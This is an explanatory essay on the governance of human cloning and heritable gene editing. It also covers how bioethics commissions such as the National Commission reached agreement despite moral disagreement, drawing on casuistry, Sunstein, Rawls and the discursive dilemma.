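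The British ban on reproductive cloning prohibits the second step, transferring the embryo to the womb. It passed quickly because Parliament did not have to reopen the debate about embryo research, which opponents had already lost there.

### The United Nations tries for a treaty

France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. By 2003 governments were choosing between two drafts. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries sponsored a treaty that would ban all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China and 11 others sponsored one that would ban reproductive cloning and let each country decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate other forms of human cloning.

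Neither draft came to a vote. In November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years, and the Assembly's legal committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Delegates from Uganda and Spain objected that the matter was too urgent to wait. The full Assembly shortened the delay to a year, but by the end of 2004 governments had given up on a treaty and begun drafting a non-binding declaration.

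The declaration asked countries to ban every kind of human cloning insofar as it was "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Some supporters said everyone could accept this ambiguous wording, because each country could decide for itself what counted as human life. Britain refused to vote for it on that basis. The committee approved it on 18 February 2005 by 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, the General Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Even with the seven more countries that later said they had meant to vote in favour, fewer than half of the 191 members would have supported it. Germany voted for the declaration and France against.

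Nobody defended reproductive cloning in the speeches after the committee's vote, which are summarised in the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Singapore's delegate complained that those who wanted to ban medical research had "hijacked" a concern that everyone shared. The American delegate said that nobody should ever produce a human life in order to destroy it for someone else's benefit. Norway and Canada prohibited both reproductive and research cloning at home, but neither supported the declaration, and Norway saw no merit in a non-binding text.

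A country that believed research cloning killed human beings had a reason to hold out, though Singapore's complaint is understandable. A treaty against reproductive cloning alone would have used up the political pressure for any treaty without restricting the practice that country thought worse. But holding out left the world without a binding rule on the one point countries agreed on. The Bush administration claimed a victory, while Britain said its research would continue, as the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reported. Some later writers have mistaken the result for a prohibition. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer*, a scientific review, states that the United Nations has banned human cloning in all forms.

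### How long does a safety argument last?

No one yet knows whether the agreement against cloning babies would last if cloning became safer. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used to make Dolly the sheep. They transferred 79 embryos to 21 females and got two healthy infants. They had used cells from a fetus because clones made from adult cells died soon after birth. Those odds would be unacceptable for a human child. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine still gives safety as one of its reasons for opposing reproductive cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a baby.

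If cloning became as safe as ordinary IVF, people who had opposed it only because of the danger would lose their reason to object. The President's Council saw this weakness in the 1997 verdict, which it described as holding "at least for the time being", and looked for permanent grounds, such as the difference between having a child and manufacturing one to a chosen design. All 17 members supported a ban with no expiry date, so safety was evidently not the only possible basis for agreement.

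Another reason the bans came easily is that hardly anyone wanted to clone a baby. The President's Council on Bioethics observed that the question of human cloning had not arisen from "a strong public demand or a long-standing need". The safety of IVF was also unknown in 1978, but thousands of infertile couples wanted it, and a ban would clearly have hurt them. Almost no one stood to lose from a ban on cloning babies, so there was little opposition to win over. This makes the bans a weaker example of moral agreement than the unanimous votes make them seem.

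Safety concerns could not produce the same agreement on research cloning, because that research destroys the embryo however good the technique becomes. A different technique eased the dispute. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells, without an egg or an embryo, and human versions followed a year later. Most laboratories that had wanted patient-matched cells switched to this method. By the time a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, far fewer people were fighting about it. The council's majority had hoped that an alternative like this might emerge if they waited, and it did, but people were no closer to agreeing on whether it was wrong to destroy embryos.

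### American law today

No federal statute bans human cloning in the United States, for babies or for research. The annual spending clause on embryo research covers cloned embryos, so researchers cannot use federal money to make them. The Food and Drug Administration has maintained since 1998 that anyone who wants to clone a child needs its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. Some lawyers doubt that it has this power. Even if it does, its role is to judge whether treatments are safe and effective, and it has no mandate to refuse a safe one on moral grounds. The main federal barrier to a cloned baby is therefore the same safety argument that the commission used in 1997, which would no longer apply if cloning became safe.

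The states have filled part of the gap. *Cloning Policy in the United States* (The New Atlantis, 2015) counted seven states that clearly banned both kinds of cloning and ten that banned only reproductive cloning. Three early state bans were set to expire in 2003 (Sonfield, 2002). California made its ban permanent before then, and Louisiana let its ban lapse.

Legislators are still proposing bans on cloning. In February 2026 the Alabama House passed a bill that would make human cloning a felony, which its sponsor described to Yellowhammer News as "proactive legislation". LegiPlex's *Alabama House Bill HB111* (2026) lists the bill's referral to a committee on 5 February as the latest action.

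## Why has heritable gene editing not been settled?

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. Almost every official body that has studied it agrees that nobody should use it to make a baby yet, mainly because of the danger to the child. Commissions gave the same reason against cloning a baby, and apparently no scientist has cloned one. But in November 2018 a scientist in China announced that he had already used gene editing to make babies. By then scientific academies had published careful conditions for going ahead, but they had no power to grant or refuse permission for the work.

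### What Asilomar decided

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off the riskiest experiments. As far as anyone knows, they all did. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

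They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Some experiments needed little more than ordinary care. Riskier ones needed sealed cabinets, or bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. A few, such as work with genes from the most dangerous pathogens, would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. The agency relaxed the guidelines as years passed without an accident.

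Asilomar is the usual example of scientists regulating themselves well, and it deserves that reputation on the question it took up, which was whether microbes might make people ill. The participants were better placed to answer that than anyone else. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. This let the participants agree in a few days, but it gave scientists no precedent for handling the moral questions when they came up later.

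### A committee that could withhold money

In 1980 the leaders of three American religious organisations (one Protestant and Orthodox, one Jewish and one Catholic) wrote to President Carter about the dangers of genetic engineering. Carter passed their letter to the President's Commission, which answered it in *Splicing Life* (1982). The commission took the complaint that scientists were "playing God" as a sign of real unease, but not as a reason for a ban. It thought that altering cells in a patient's own body resembled other experimental treatments, but that changes that the patient's children would inherit called for much more caution.

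This report led the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to take on human gene therapy. Brian and Cook-Deegan call the report the basis for the committee, which can't be quite right, since the committee had existed since 1974. In 1985 the committee published its "Points to Consider", a list of questions for anyone proposing such a treatment, and it reviewed the proposals in public. In the same document, the committee said it would not, for the time being, consider proposals to alter the germline, meaning eggs, sperm or embryos.

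The rule was crude but clear, and American universities could not afford to lose NIH money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, had tried gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and his post as department head. No committee had similar power over a scientist who didn't need American money.

### "Broad societal consensus"

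In 2012 scientists turned CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, into a tool for editing genes. A short piece of RNA guides a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA, and the gene changes when the cell repairs the cut. CRISPR was cheap and easy enough for an ordinary laboratory to use. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported trying it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington.

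*On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organising committee's closing statement, published by the National Academies, said it would be irresponsible to edit the germline of a future child until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Any use would also need proper regulation. The committee acknowledged that each nation had authority over its own territory, but pointed out that all nations share the human genome. It asked the academies to create a permanent international forum that would include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and the general public.

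David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, chaired the committee, and Berg was a member. Its twelve members, mostly scientists, had met for three days. They had no public mandate and, to their credit, did not claim to speak for the public, but they did not define "societal consensus".

The requirement for public agreement lasted 14 months. The National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017), written by a different committee, concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted, but only following much more research". Under its ten criteria, doctors could edit only to prevent a serious disease, only when there was no reasonable alternative, and only by changing a gene to a version already common in healthy people. They would have to be as open as patients' privacy allowed and plan to follow the children's health over several generations. The public would still take part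 in reassessing the risks and benefits.

The 2017 committee expected people to support these criteria for different reasons. It suggested that some opponents might accept them because they seemed strict enough to prevent every trial. It conceded that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" were "necessarily vague", and left societies, doctors and patients to interpret them. The criteria had no immediate use in the United States, because since December 2015 a clause in the annual spending law has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such trials.

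Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics went further in *Genome editing and human reproduction*, published in July 2018. The council held that heritable editing could be morally acceptable if it was consistent with the future person's welfare and unlikely to increase social division or disadvantage. It did not limit editing to preventing disease, but it wanted a wide public debate before Parliament changed the law.

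### He Jiankui

Four months later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. Their father had HIV, and He had tried to disable the gene CCR5, whose protein the virus uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born in 2019. An official investigation found that He had forged the ethics approval, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. He told The New York Times (2026) in January that the three children were "healthy, beautiful babies", but nobody independent has examined them.

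He Jiankui's work did not meet the 2017 criteria. HIV is serious, but a father doesn't pass it on through his genes, and clinics can already wash sperm to prevent infection. Some healthy Europeans carry a disabled version of CCR5, but instead of reproducing that version, He created new mutations whose effects nobody knew. He also worked in secret.

A researcher who wanted permission could still find something like it in the guidance. In 2015 the academies said that going ahead with heritable editing would be irresponsible unless certain conditions were met, whereas in 2017 the American academies said that it might be allowed if certain conditions were met. The two statements are logically close, but scientists could more easily treat the second as a checklist. Its most important terms were open to interpretation, and no committee was responsible for deciding whether a project qualified, so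 a scientist could make that judgement alone. China had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003, but its rules carried no criminal penalty.

The summit organisers' first response shows how much the guidance left open. The National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018), issued on 26 November, cited the American and Nuffield reports and said that whether He's work conformed with them "remains to be determined". The organisers had only just heard the news, which partly excuses them. Several American scientists had known of He's plans for months, and some had tried to dissuade him, but there was no obvious authority for them to alert.

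Clearer guidance probably would not have stopped He Jiankui, who was willing to forge documents. But it would have made it harder for him to see himself as a pioneer working within an emerging consensus. The week of his announcement, a journal published an article in which he and his colleagues set out their own ethical principles for editing embryos. The journal later retracted it.

### From condemnation to a pathway

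Two days after that first response, the organisers of the second summit, in Hong Kong, condemned the experiment as irresponsible. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) listed the experiment's flaws, beginning with the lack of an adequate medical reason. The organisers also said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of heritable editing, circulated a news report that some scientists had hoped for a global moratorium instead.

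The *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) was angrier, arguing that He had violated the consensus condition, which was supposed to reassure the public that scientists could regulate themselves. The organisers, however, had dropped that condition from their own list. They expected public acceptance to vary by country, and policies to vary with it. In *Wake-Up Call From Hong Kong* (2018), the heads of three national academies conceded that the ability to edit the human genome had outpaced efforts to govern it.

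The twelve people who had written the 2015 condition were now divided. Five helped write the Hong Kong statement. Four others, including Berg, joined a call in *Nature* in March 2019 for governments to declare that they would not allow heritable editing. *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019) reported that the 18 signatories wanted a pause of about five years rather than a permanent ban. Each country could then decide for itself, provided it consulted others and found broad consensus at home.

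Governments did not take up the proposal. America's National Academies and Britain's Royal Society instead appointed an international commission to define a responsible route to clinical use, should any nation decide to permit it. In *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the commission said nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could make precise changes reliably, without unwanted ones. It said the first uses should be for serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no chance of having a healthy child who was genetically theirs. It also proposed an international scientific panel to assess the evidence, and a way to report rogue experiments.

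In *Heritable human genome editing*, the bioethicist Jackie Leach Scully (2020) noted that the commission concentrated on scientific and technical questions. Scully thought this was better than adding a couple of chapters on ethics at the end, because the ethical questions needed far more than that. The World Health Organization (WHO) had set up a separate committee on governance. In 2019 the committee said it was "irresponsible at this time for anyone to proceed". Its main reports, published in 2021, recommended a registry of research, a channel for whistleblowers and stronger national oversight. They did not set a test for when a country could go ahead, and the WHO has no power to enforce one.

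The third summit met in London in March 2023. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) judged that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". To become acceptable, it would at least have to be reasonably safe and effective, legal, and subject to rigorous oversight. Inf'OGM, a French organisation that reports critically on genetic engineering, relayed campaigners' complaints that the summit had hardly discussed the values at stake.

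The scientific requirements became more detailed over these eight years. The role of the public changed more.

| Source | What had to come from society |
| --- | --- |
| National Academies, first summit, 2015 | "Broad societal consensus" |
| National Academies, 2017 report | "Broad ongoing participation and input by the public" |
| Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2018 | Wide debate before any change in British law |
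| National Academies, second summit, 2018 | "Attention to societal effects" |
| National Academies and the Royal Society, 2020 | "Extensive societal dialogue" before a country decides |
| Royal Society, third summit, 2023 | Legal approval |

Legal approval is a much weaker condition than consensus, because a company would need only one country to allow heritable gene editing. But it is easier to verify, since anyone can find out whether a country has passed a law.

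### Ten more years

In May 2025, three organisations representing scientists and companies that work on gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that heritable editing is unsafe and medically unnecessary, and that the world lacks the regulation and ethical agreement it would need. The organisations also wanted stronger legal bans, and wanted universities and suppliers to deny money, recognition and equipment to anyone who violated the moratorium. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the declaration had no legal force.

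These organisations acknowledged that they have an interest in the matter, though this doesn't make their safety argument wrong. Their members treat patients with gene edits that the patients' children will not inherit, and a scandal over edited babies could damage trust in the whole field.

Companies were already working towards heritable editing. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a start-up with about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI, was researching embryo editing and had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not try to create a baby until it had shown that editing was safe. That month the three organisations repeated their call for a moratorium in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, and added that nobody should proceed without safety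 data from several generations of monkeys or apes. Macaques take roughly four years to mature, so such a study could easily outlast the moratorium.

Another company, Origin Genomics in New York, wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

### A more precise editor

The scientific case against editing embryos was strongest when CRISPR was the only practical tool. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos that carried a gene for blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of the DNA and nicks one strand instead of cutting both.

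In June 2026 Egli's team reported its base-editing results in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The team targeted PCSK9, which affects cholesterol, and a pair of genes for fetal haemoglobin. In one experiment on 77 cells from 13 embryos, both copies of PCSK9 had the intended change in 61 per cent of the cells, one copy in 23 per cent, and neither in 16 per cent. The team found no large deletions, and the two targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells tested. When the team used CRISPR at the same sites, those chromosomes often broke.

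Seven of the nine embryos the team checked for uniformity were mosaics, in which some cells had the edit and others didn't. The editor aimed at the haemoglobin genes also changed DNA at 11 of the 14 other places the researchers examined, although the one aimed at PCSK9 made almost no unintended changes. Jerabek and colleagues called clinical use "premature" and noted that neither of their edits would qualify under the academies' criteria.

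Mosaics are especially difficult for any safety standard to deal with. Before transferring an embryo, a clinic can test a few cells, usually from the part that forms the placenta. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that such a sample can't show whether every cell has the right edit, and that testing every cell would destroy the embryo. So unless scientists can prevent mosaics altogether, doctors wouldn't know whether an edit had fully worked until after the child was born, and might not know even then.

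Reactions to the preprint were divided. The biochemist Alexis Komor said in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* that "the cat's out of the bag." Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, told The New York Times that the team had given "baby improvers" a how-to manual. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist, called the method promising. Egli said that scientists should supply data and then "let others take over" the discussion. The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler (2026) disagreed in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, arguing that scientists must be deeply involved. Knoepfler supports a temporary moratorium on edited babies but not a ban on laboratory research. Some of that research has nothing to do with making babies. For example, the University of Cambridge's *First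 use of precision editing to study human embryo development* (2026) announced that scientists had used base editing to study what a gene does in early embryos.

Egli can't use federal money for this work, so the next experiments will be supported by Nucleus Genomics, a company that would like to sell the results. Nucleus screens IVF embryos for disease risks and for genes linked to traits such as height and intelligence, and it has advertised in the New York subway with the words "have your best baby". Its chief clinical officer, Nathan Treff, co-wrote the preprint.

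### The case for cautious use

Supporters of heritable editing start with couples who carry an inherited disease. IVF clinics can test these couples' embryos and transfer an unaffected one, which is enough for most couples. If both parents carry one copy of the gene for cystic fibrosis, on average three in four of their embryos will not have the disease. But some couples produce only a few embryos, and all of them may be affected. Treff argues that editing would let such couples use embryos they now have to discard.

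Urnov replies that doctors have used ordinary IVF safely millions of times, whereas editing will always carry some risk. The geneticist Michèle Ramsay, who sat on the 2020 commission, thinks it would be exceptionally rare for every embryo a couple could produce to have the disease. Those few couples have a real medical reason for editing, but having too few embryos is a much weaker reason to experiment on a child, since a couple can usually try another cycle of IVF.

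A more ambitious proposal is to lower the risk of common conditions such as heart disease by editing several genes at once. Peter Visscher and colleagues modelled this in *Nature* in 2025 and calculated that it could greatly reduce the risk. According to Wits University, Ramsay and the geneticist Janine Scholefield object that nobody yet knows which combinations of genes to edit. Egli guesses that three to five edits might be possible in one embryo.

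Other supporters challenge the moral presumption against editing. The South African legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argues that editing falls under people's constitutional right to make their own reproductive decisions, so the state has to justify any restriction. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers* (2026) reported an argument by the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan that new ways of reversing an edit undermine the traditional prohibition. Reversible edits would partly answer one of the 2015 summit's objections, that edits would be hard to remove from the population, but they would do less for a child whom an edit had already harmed.

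Supporters could also ask what a moratorium is supposed to achieve. If governments had adopted the five-year pause proposed in 2019, it would have ended in 2024 with the same questions open. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026), the latter the head of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, want the present moratorium to continue until there is proper governance and "society reaches a consensus on its use". The consensus requirement repeats the 2015 condition, which is still undefined.

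### Nobody to say yes or no

No inspector can verify broad societal consensus the way one can check the 14-day rule against a laboratory's records. The 2015 statement made consensus a condition but didn't specify whether it meant agreement within one country or across the world, how large a majority would be enough, or who would declare that it existed. Opponents could therefore treat the condition as a ban, while supporters could treat it as approval that would come later. The 2019 proposal came closest to an answer by leaving each government to judge opinion in its own country.

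Taken literally, the condition would also have blocked most of Britain's settlements. The 1990 vote on embryo research was far from unanimous, but it settled the question because Parliament had the authority to decide it, and the losing side knew where to go to reopen it. Britain approved mitochondrial donation, which is also heritable, without asking any other country, even though one could argue that the standard should be higher for a change that people's descendants will carry abroad.

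Most countries with a policy on heritable gene editing prohibit it. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies in 96 countries, 75 of which prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. None explicitly permitted it. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty that binds about thirty European states, also forbids heritable changes. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. But national bans do little to stop a clinic that is willing to move. In 2016 a New York doctor announced that he had carried out a form of mitochondrial donation in Mexico, where, he said, there were no rules.

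An international regulator could close that gap. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (October 2026) reported on an article by Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson that called for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight. Governments seem unlikely to give such a body real power, since they couldn't even agree on a treaty against cloning babies. A national regulator that can examine an application and refuse it is more realistic, and the United States could have one if Congress dropped its spending clause. Critics of editing may not want that, because the regulator could also approve applications.

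In 2024 South Africa's national research ethics council issued guidelines with a section on heritable editing. Some scholars read this advice as permission and concluded that the country had become the first to allow it. The council withdrew the section in 2025, and maintains that neither the guidelines nor the law authorised editing as a treatment. A national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision. The legal scholars Thaldar and Sheetal Soni told the meeting that the country needed a proper legislative process that did not assume the answer. South African law bans reproductive cloning, but lawyers still disagree about whether that ban covers gene editing.

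## How did commissioners who disagreed about morality reach joint conclusions?

Small groups of people who disagree about morality have often agreed on a rule. The best-documented example is the National Commission, which advised the American government on research with human subjects from 1974 to 1978. Its members were deeply divided over abortion, and their first task was to decide what research scientists could do on fetuses.

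### Four months to agree on the fetus

Two senators, Edward Kennedy and James Buckley, had settled a fight over fetal research by agreeing to suspend the research until the commission reported. According to Gray, both visibly influenced the choice of members. The eleven members included David Louisell, a law professor strongly opposed to abortion, and Kenneth Ryan, who headed obstetrics and gynaecology at Harvard. The commission's *Belmont Report* also lists a behavioural biologist, the president of the National Council of Negro Women, and the bioethicist Albert Jonsen, who was then a Catholic priest. The members elected Ryan as chair at their first meeting. Their report on the fetus was due four months after they took office.

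The deadline set the pattern for the next four years. Members met every month on a Friday and Saturday, in public and with reporters present, and had dinner together on the Friday night. The staff drafted text from the meeting transcripts and mailed it out ten days before the next meeting. Members then checked the drafts, often line by line, against what they had agreed. (Jonsen, however, remembers commissioners typing much of the text themselves.) In the first few months, members forced out their executive director, an official of the National Institutes of Health, because he had a conflict of interest in an inquiry into research that his own agency funded. Two members died and nobody replaced them, but the rest served to the end.

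Gray thinks these habits made members take one another's views seriously. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one commission which habit mattered. On its successor, the President's Commission, 21 people served in eleven seats, the president appointed the chair, and a staff member recalled no family feeling. The commission still endorsed *Defining Death* unanimously, but its staff worked out most of the arguments and its members mainly supervised. Trust probably matters more when members have to work out the arguments themselves.

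The fetal report of 1975 shows how far the members agreed. They held that a woman's decision to have an abortion did not reduce the protection owed to the fetus, so research that could not benefit a fetus in the womb could expose it to no more than minimal risk, whether or not the woman planned an abortion. Members could accept this without deciding whether abortion was wrong, but they disagreed about what counted as a risk. If a drug might cause harm only months later, some thought it posed little risk to a fetus that would be aborted before then. Others thought this reasoning denied the fetus the equal protection they had agreed on. They left the difficult proposals to a national review body, a role the Ethics Advisory Board came to fill. The commission printed Louisell's dissent from part of the report.

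### Did the cases come before the principles?

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on the staff, noticed that commissioners usually agreed even on detailed recommendations but justified them differently. In a 1981 passage that Benjamin quotes, he wrote that "they could not agree why they agreed about it". The Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones.

Toulmin and Jonsen built a theory on this experience in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They argue that people understand morality mainly through clear examples of right and wrong, such as an obvious cruelty or an obvious lie, which even a small child can recognise. Casuistry means reasoning from cases. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who wrote most of the Belmont Report, describes the method in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*. A casuist starts with settled cases, then compares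 their main features with those of the disputed case.

Suppose a scientist wants to take blood from healthy children. Nearly everyone would agree that a doctor may offer a dying child an experimental drug, and that nobody may give a healthy child a dangerous disease to see what happens. Giving a child a puzzle to solve is plainly harmless. A casuist asks which of these cases the blood test most resembles in its risk, its benefit to the child and whether the child can refuse. Commissioners seem to have reasoned this way at least some of the time. Toulmin told HHS, the federal health department, about a public hearing at which a lawyer denounced all research on young children. Afterwards the commissioners said they must find some way of "decriminalizing Piaget", meaning the psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how children think. They were surer that Piaget had done nothing wrong than of any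 principle that would condemn him.

Jonsen gave a harder example in another interview, HHS's *Albert Jonsen*, recorded in 2004. The commission could not find a general rule for research that would put children at more than minimal risk, with no direct benefit to them, in an emergency such as a polio epidemic. It concluded that somebody would have to wait for an actual case and judge the size of the risk and the urgency of the need.

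Congress had also told the commission to identify the basic ethical principles of research. Members did most of this at a four-day retreat in February 1976, at the conference centre that gave the Belmont Report its name. They started with as many as seven principles and reduced them to three. Respect for persons requires researchers to get informed consent. Beneficence requires them to weigh the risks against the benefits. Justice governs whom they choose as subjects, which was a concern because researchers had often used prisoners, minorities and the poor. The report came out in 1978, after two more years of drafts. Jonsen considered the report secondary to the commission's recommendations on particular kinds of research.

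Beauchamp gives the principles a larger role. In HHS's *Tom Beauchamp*, he calls them the framework the commission operated on, and says that after the retreat nobody seriously disputed the three terms. But when he joined the staff and asked its director what the terms meant, the director wasn't sure, and doubted that the commissioners were either. Beauchamp had to work out the meaning by talking to them. As he wrote, he kept checking the commission's other reports to make sure he wasn't contradicting them. Members found his draft too philosophical and had him take out Kant and Mill. He estimates that their formal discussions of the report would fill fewer than 100 pages of transcript.

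All three witnesses remember the commission using the method they later defended in print. Jonsen and Toulmin wrote a book in favour of casuistry, and Beauchamp and James Childress wrote the best-known textbook based on principles. By the time of the retreat, the commission had finished only its report on the fetus, so the claim that cases came first fits that report best. Members already had the three principles when they wrote about prisoners and children. Still, they can't have derived their recommendations from three terms that nobody could confidently define. It seems more likely that they used the principles as reminders of what to consider, and that their decisions about cases gradually gave the principles meaning.

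Beauchamp's own theory is close to this. He holds that abstract principles have little practical content until people "specify" them by working out detailed rules for actual situations. He also holds that casuistry and principles support each other. Toulmin remained critical, telling HHS that the commissioners had been too easily satisfied with their three principles and had not thought enough about how to balance them.

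*Getting Down to Cases*, a critical chapter on Jonsen and Toulmin's casuistry, points out that it is hard to decide which cases are morally significant. This weakness matters for newer questions. Commissioners could start from the case of Piaget because none of them thought he was a criminal. There is no such agreed starting point for an embryo in a dish. One person will compare it to a child and another to a tissue sample, and the choice of comparison largely decides the answer.

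### Sunstein and Rawls

The commissioners reached what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing about judges, called an "incompletely theorized agreement" in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994). This means that people agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without agreeing on the deeper theory. For example, people may agree to protect an endangered species, some because they think we have duties to nature, others because the species keeps an ecosystem stable or might yield a medicine.

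Sunstein thinks judges have good reasons to agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. They have many cases to decide and little time, they must go on working together, and they show respect by not attacking one another's deepest beliefs when the case doesn't require it. Most of this also applies to a commission, especially one with four months to report on fetal research.

Sunstein also describes the opposite pattern, in which people agree on a general principle but not on what follows from it. Most people believe in racial equality, for instance, but disagree about affirmative action. The three Belmont principles look like an agreement of this kind. The commissioners therefore agreed on some very general principles and on many specific recommendations, but they had no shared argument leading from the principles to the recommendations.

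The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for a whole society in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same basic principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. A Catholic might reach them through natural law and a secular humanist by some other route, as the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) explains. The main difference from Sunstein is that Rawls hoped people who disagree about particular issues could agree on abstract principles, while Sunstein was more interested in people who disagree about principles but can agree on a particular case. Sunstein's term fits what Toulmin saw better than Rawls's, which Benjamin uses, because the commissioners agreed on what to do about prisoners and children and left each member to decide on the theory behind it.

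Rawls's work is more helpful on whether an agreement will last. *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce based on people's interests that lasts only while circumstances stay the same. People who think a rule is right have a reason to keep it even after they gain the power to change it, unlike people who accepted it only as the best deal available.

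Benjamin makes a similar distinction between consensus and compromise, and classes the Warnock Committee's 14-day limit as a compromise. Compromises can last for decades, as this one has. But a unanimous vote doesn't reveal whether members believe in the rule or have merely settled for it, and the difference may not become clear until somebody has a chance to reopen the question.

### When the reasons and the conclusion don't match

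Suppose a commission of three must decide whether to allow a kind of embryo research. All three accept that the research should go ahead only if the embryo lacks full moral status and the benefit is large.

| | The embryo lacks full moral status | The benefit is large | Allow the research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
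| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

A majority accepts each of the two conditions for allowing the research, yet a majority also votes against allowing it, even though no member has made a mistake. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces this problem, called the discursive dilemma, to work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts with several judges, and notes that it applies just as well to an expert committee.

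If the commission votes on the conclusion and then asks its staff to write up the reasons, the staff can't write that the embryo has full moral status, because only C thinks so, or that the benefit is too small, because only B thinks so. If they record the majority's view on each point, the report will make a complete case for the research and then recommend against it.

The commission could instead vote on the two conditions and derive its conclusion from the results. List calls this the premise-based procedure in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*. The resulting report is coherent but allows research that two of the three members oppose. The procedure also gives B a reason to lie. If B pretends to believe that the embryo has full moral status, the first condition fails by 2 to 1 and the commission rejects the research. Whoever chooses between the two procedures, perhaps a chair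 setting the agenda, also chooses the outcome.

List's other example comes closer to what Toulmin saw. Three legislators want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific, one for religious and one for economic reasons. Any of these reasons would be enough, but each would lose 2 to 1 in a vote, so if the legislators voted on reasons first, they would reject a policy they all support. A commission whose members agree for different reasons could do the same if it settled its reasons before its recommendations.

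Nobody seems to have counted how often real commissions run into this problem. List calculates that if every combination of opinions is equally likely, the two procedures conflict a quarter of the time in a large group deciding on two conditions. On the same assumption, the figure is about 9 per cent for three members and 22 per cent for eleven, the size of the National Commission. Real opinions aren't random, so these figures show only that the problem isn't a rare oddity.

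A better voting rule won't remove this problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) discuss their proof that no procedure can always produce consistent group judgements on connected questions while meeting a few modest conditions. As List states them, the procedure must accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, count all members equally, treat every question alike and leave none undecided. A commission has to give up one of these conditions. It can leave the reasons undecided and vote only on what to do, as Sunstein's judges would. It can treat the questions differently, by voting on the premises and deducing the answer. Or it can keep talking in the hope that members' opinions move closer together, which was roughly the purpose of the National Commission's monthly weekend meetings, though talking doesn't always work.

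### Does consensus hide disagreement?

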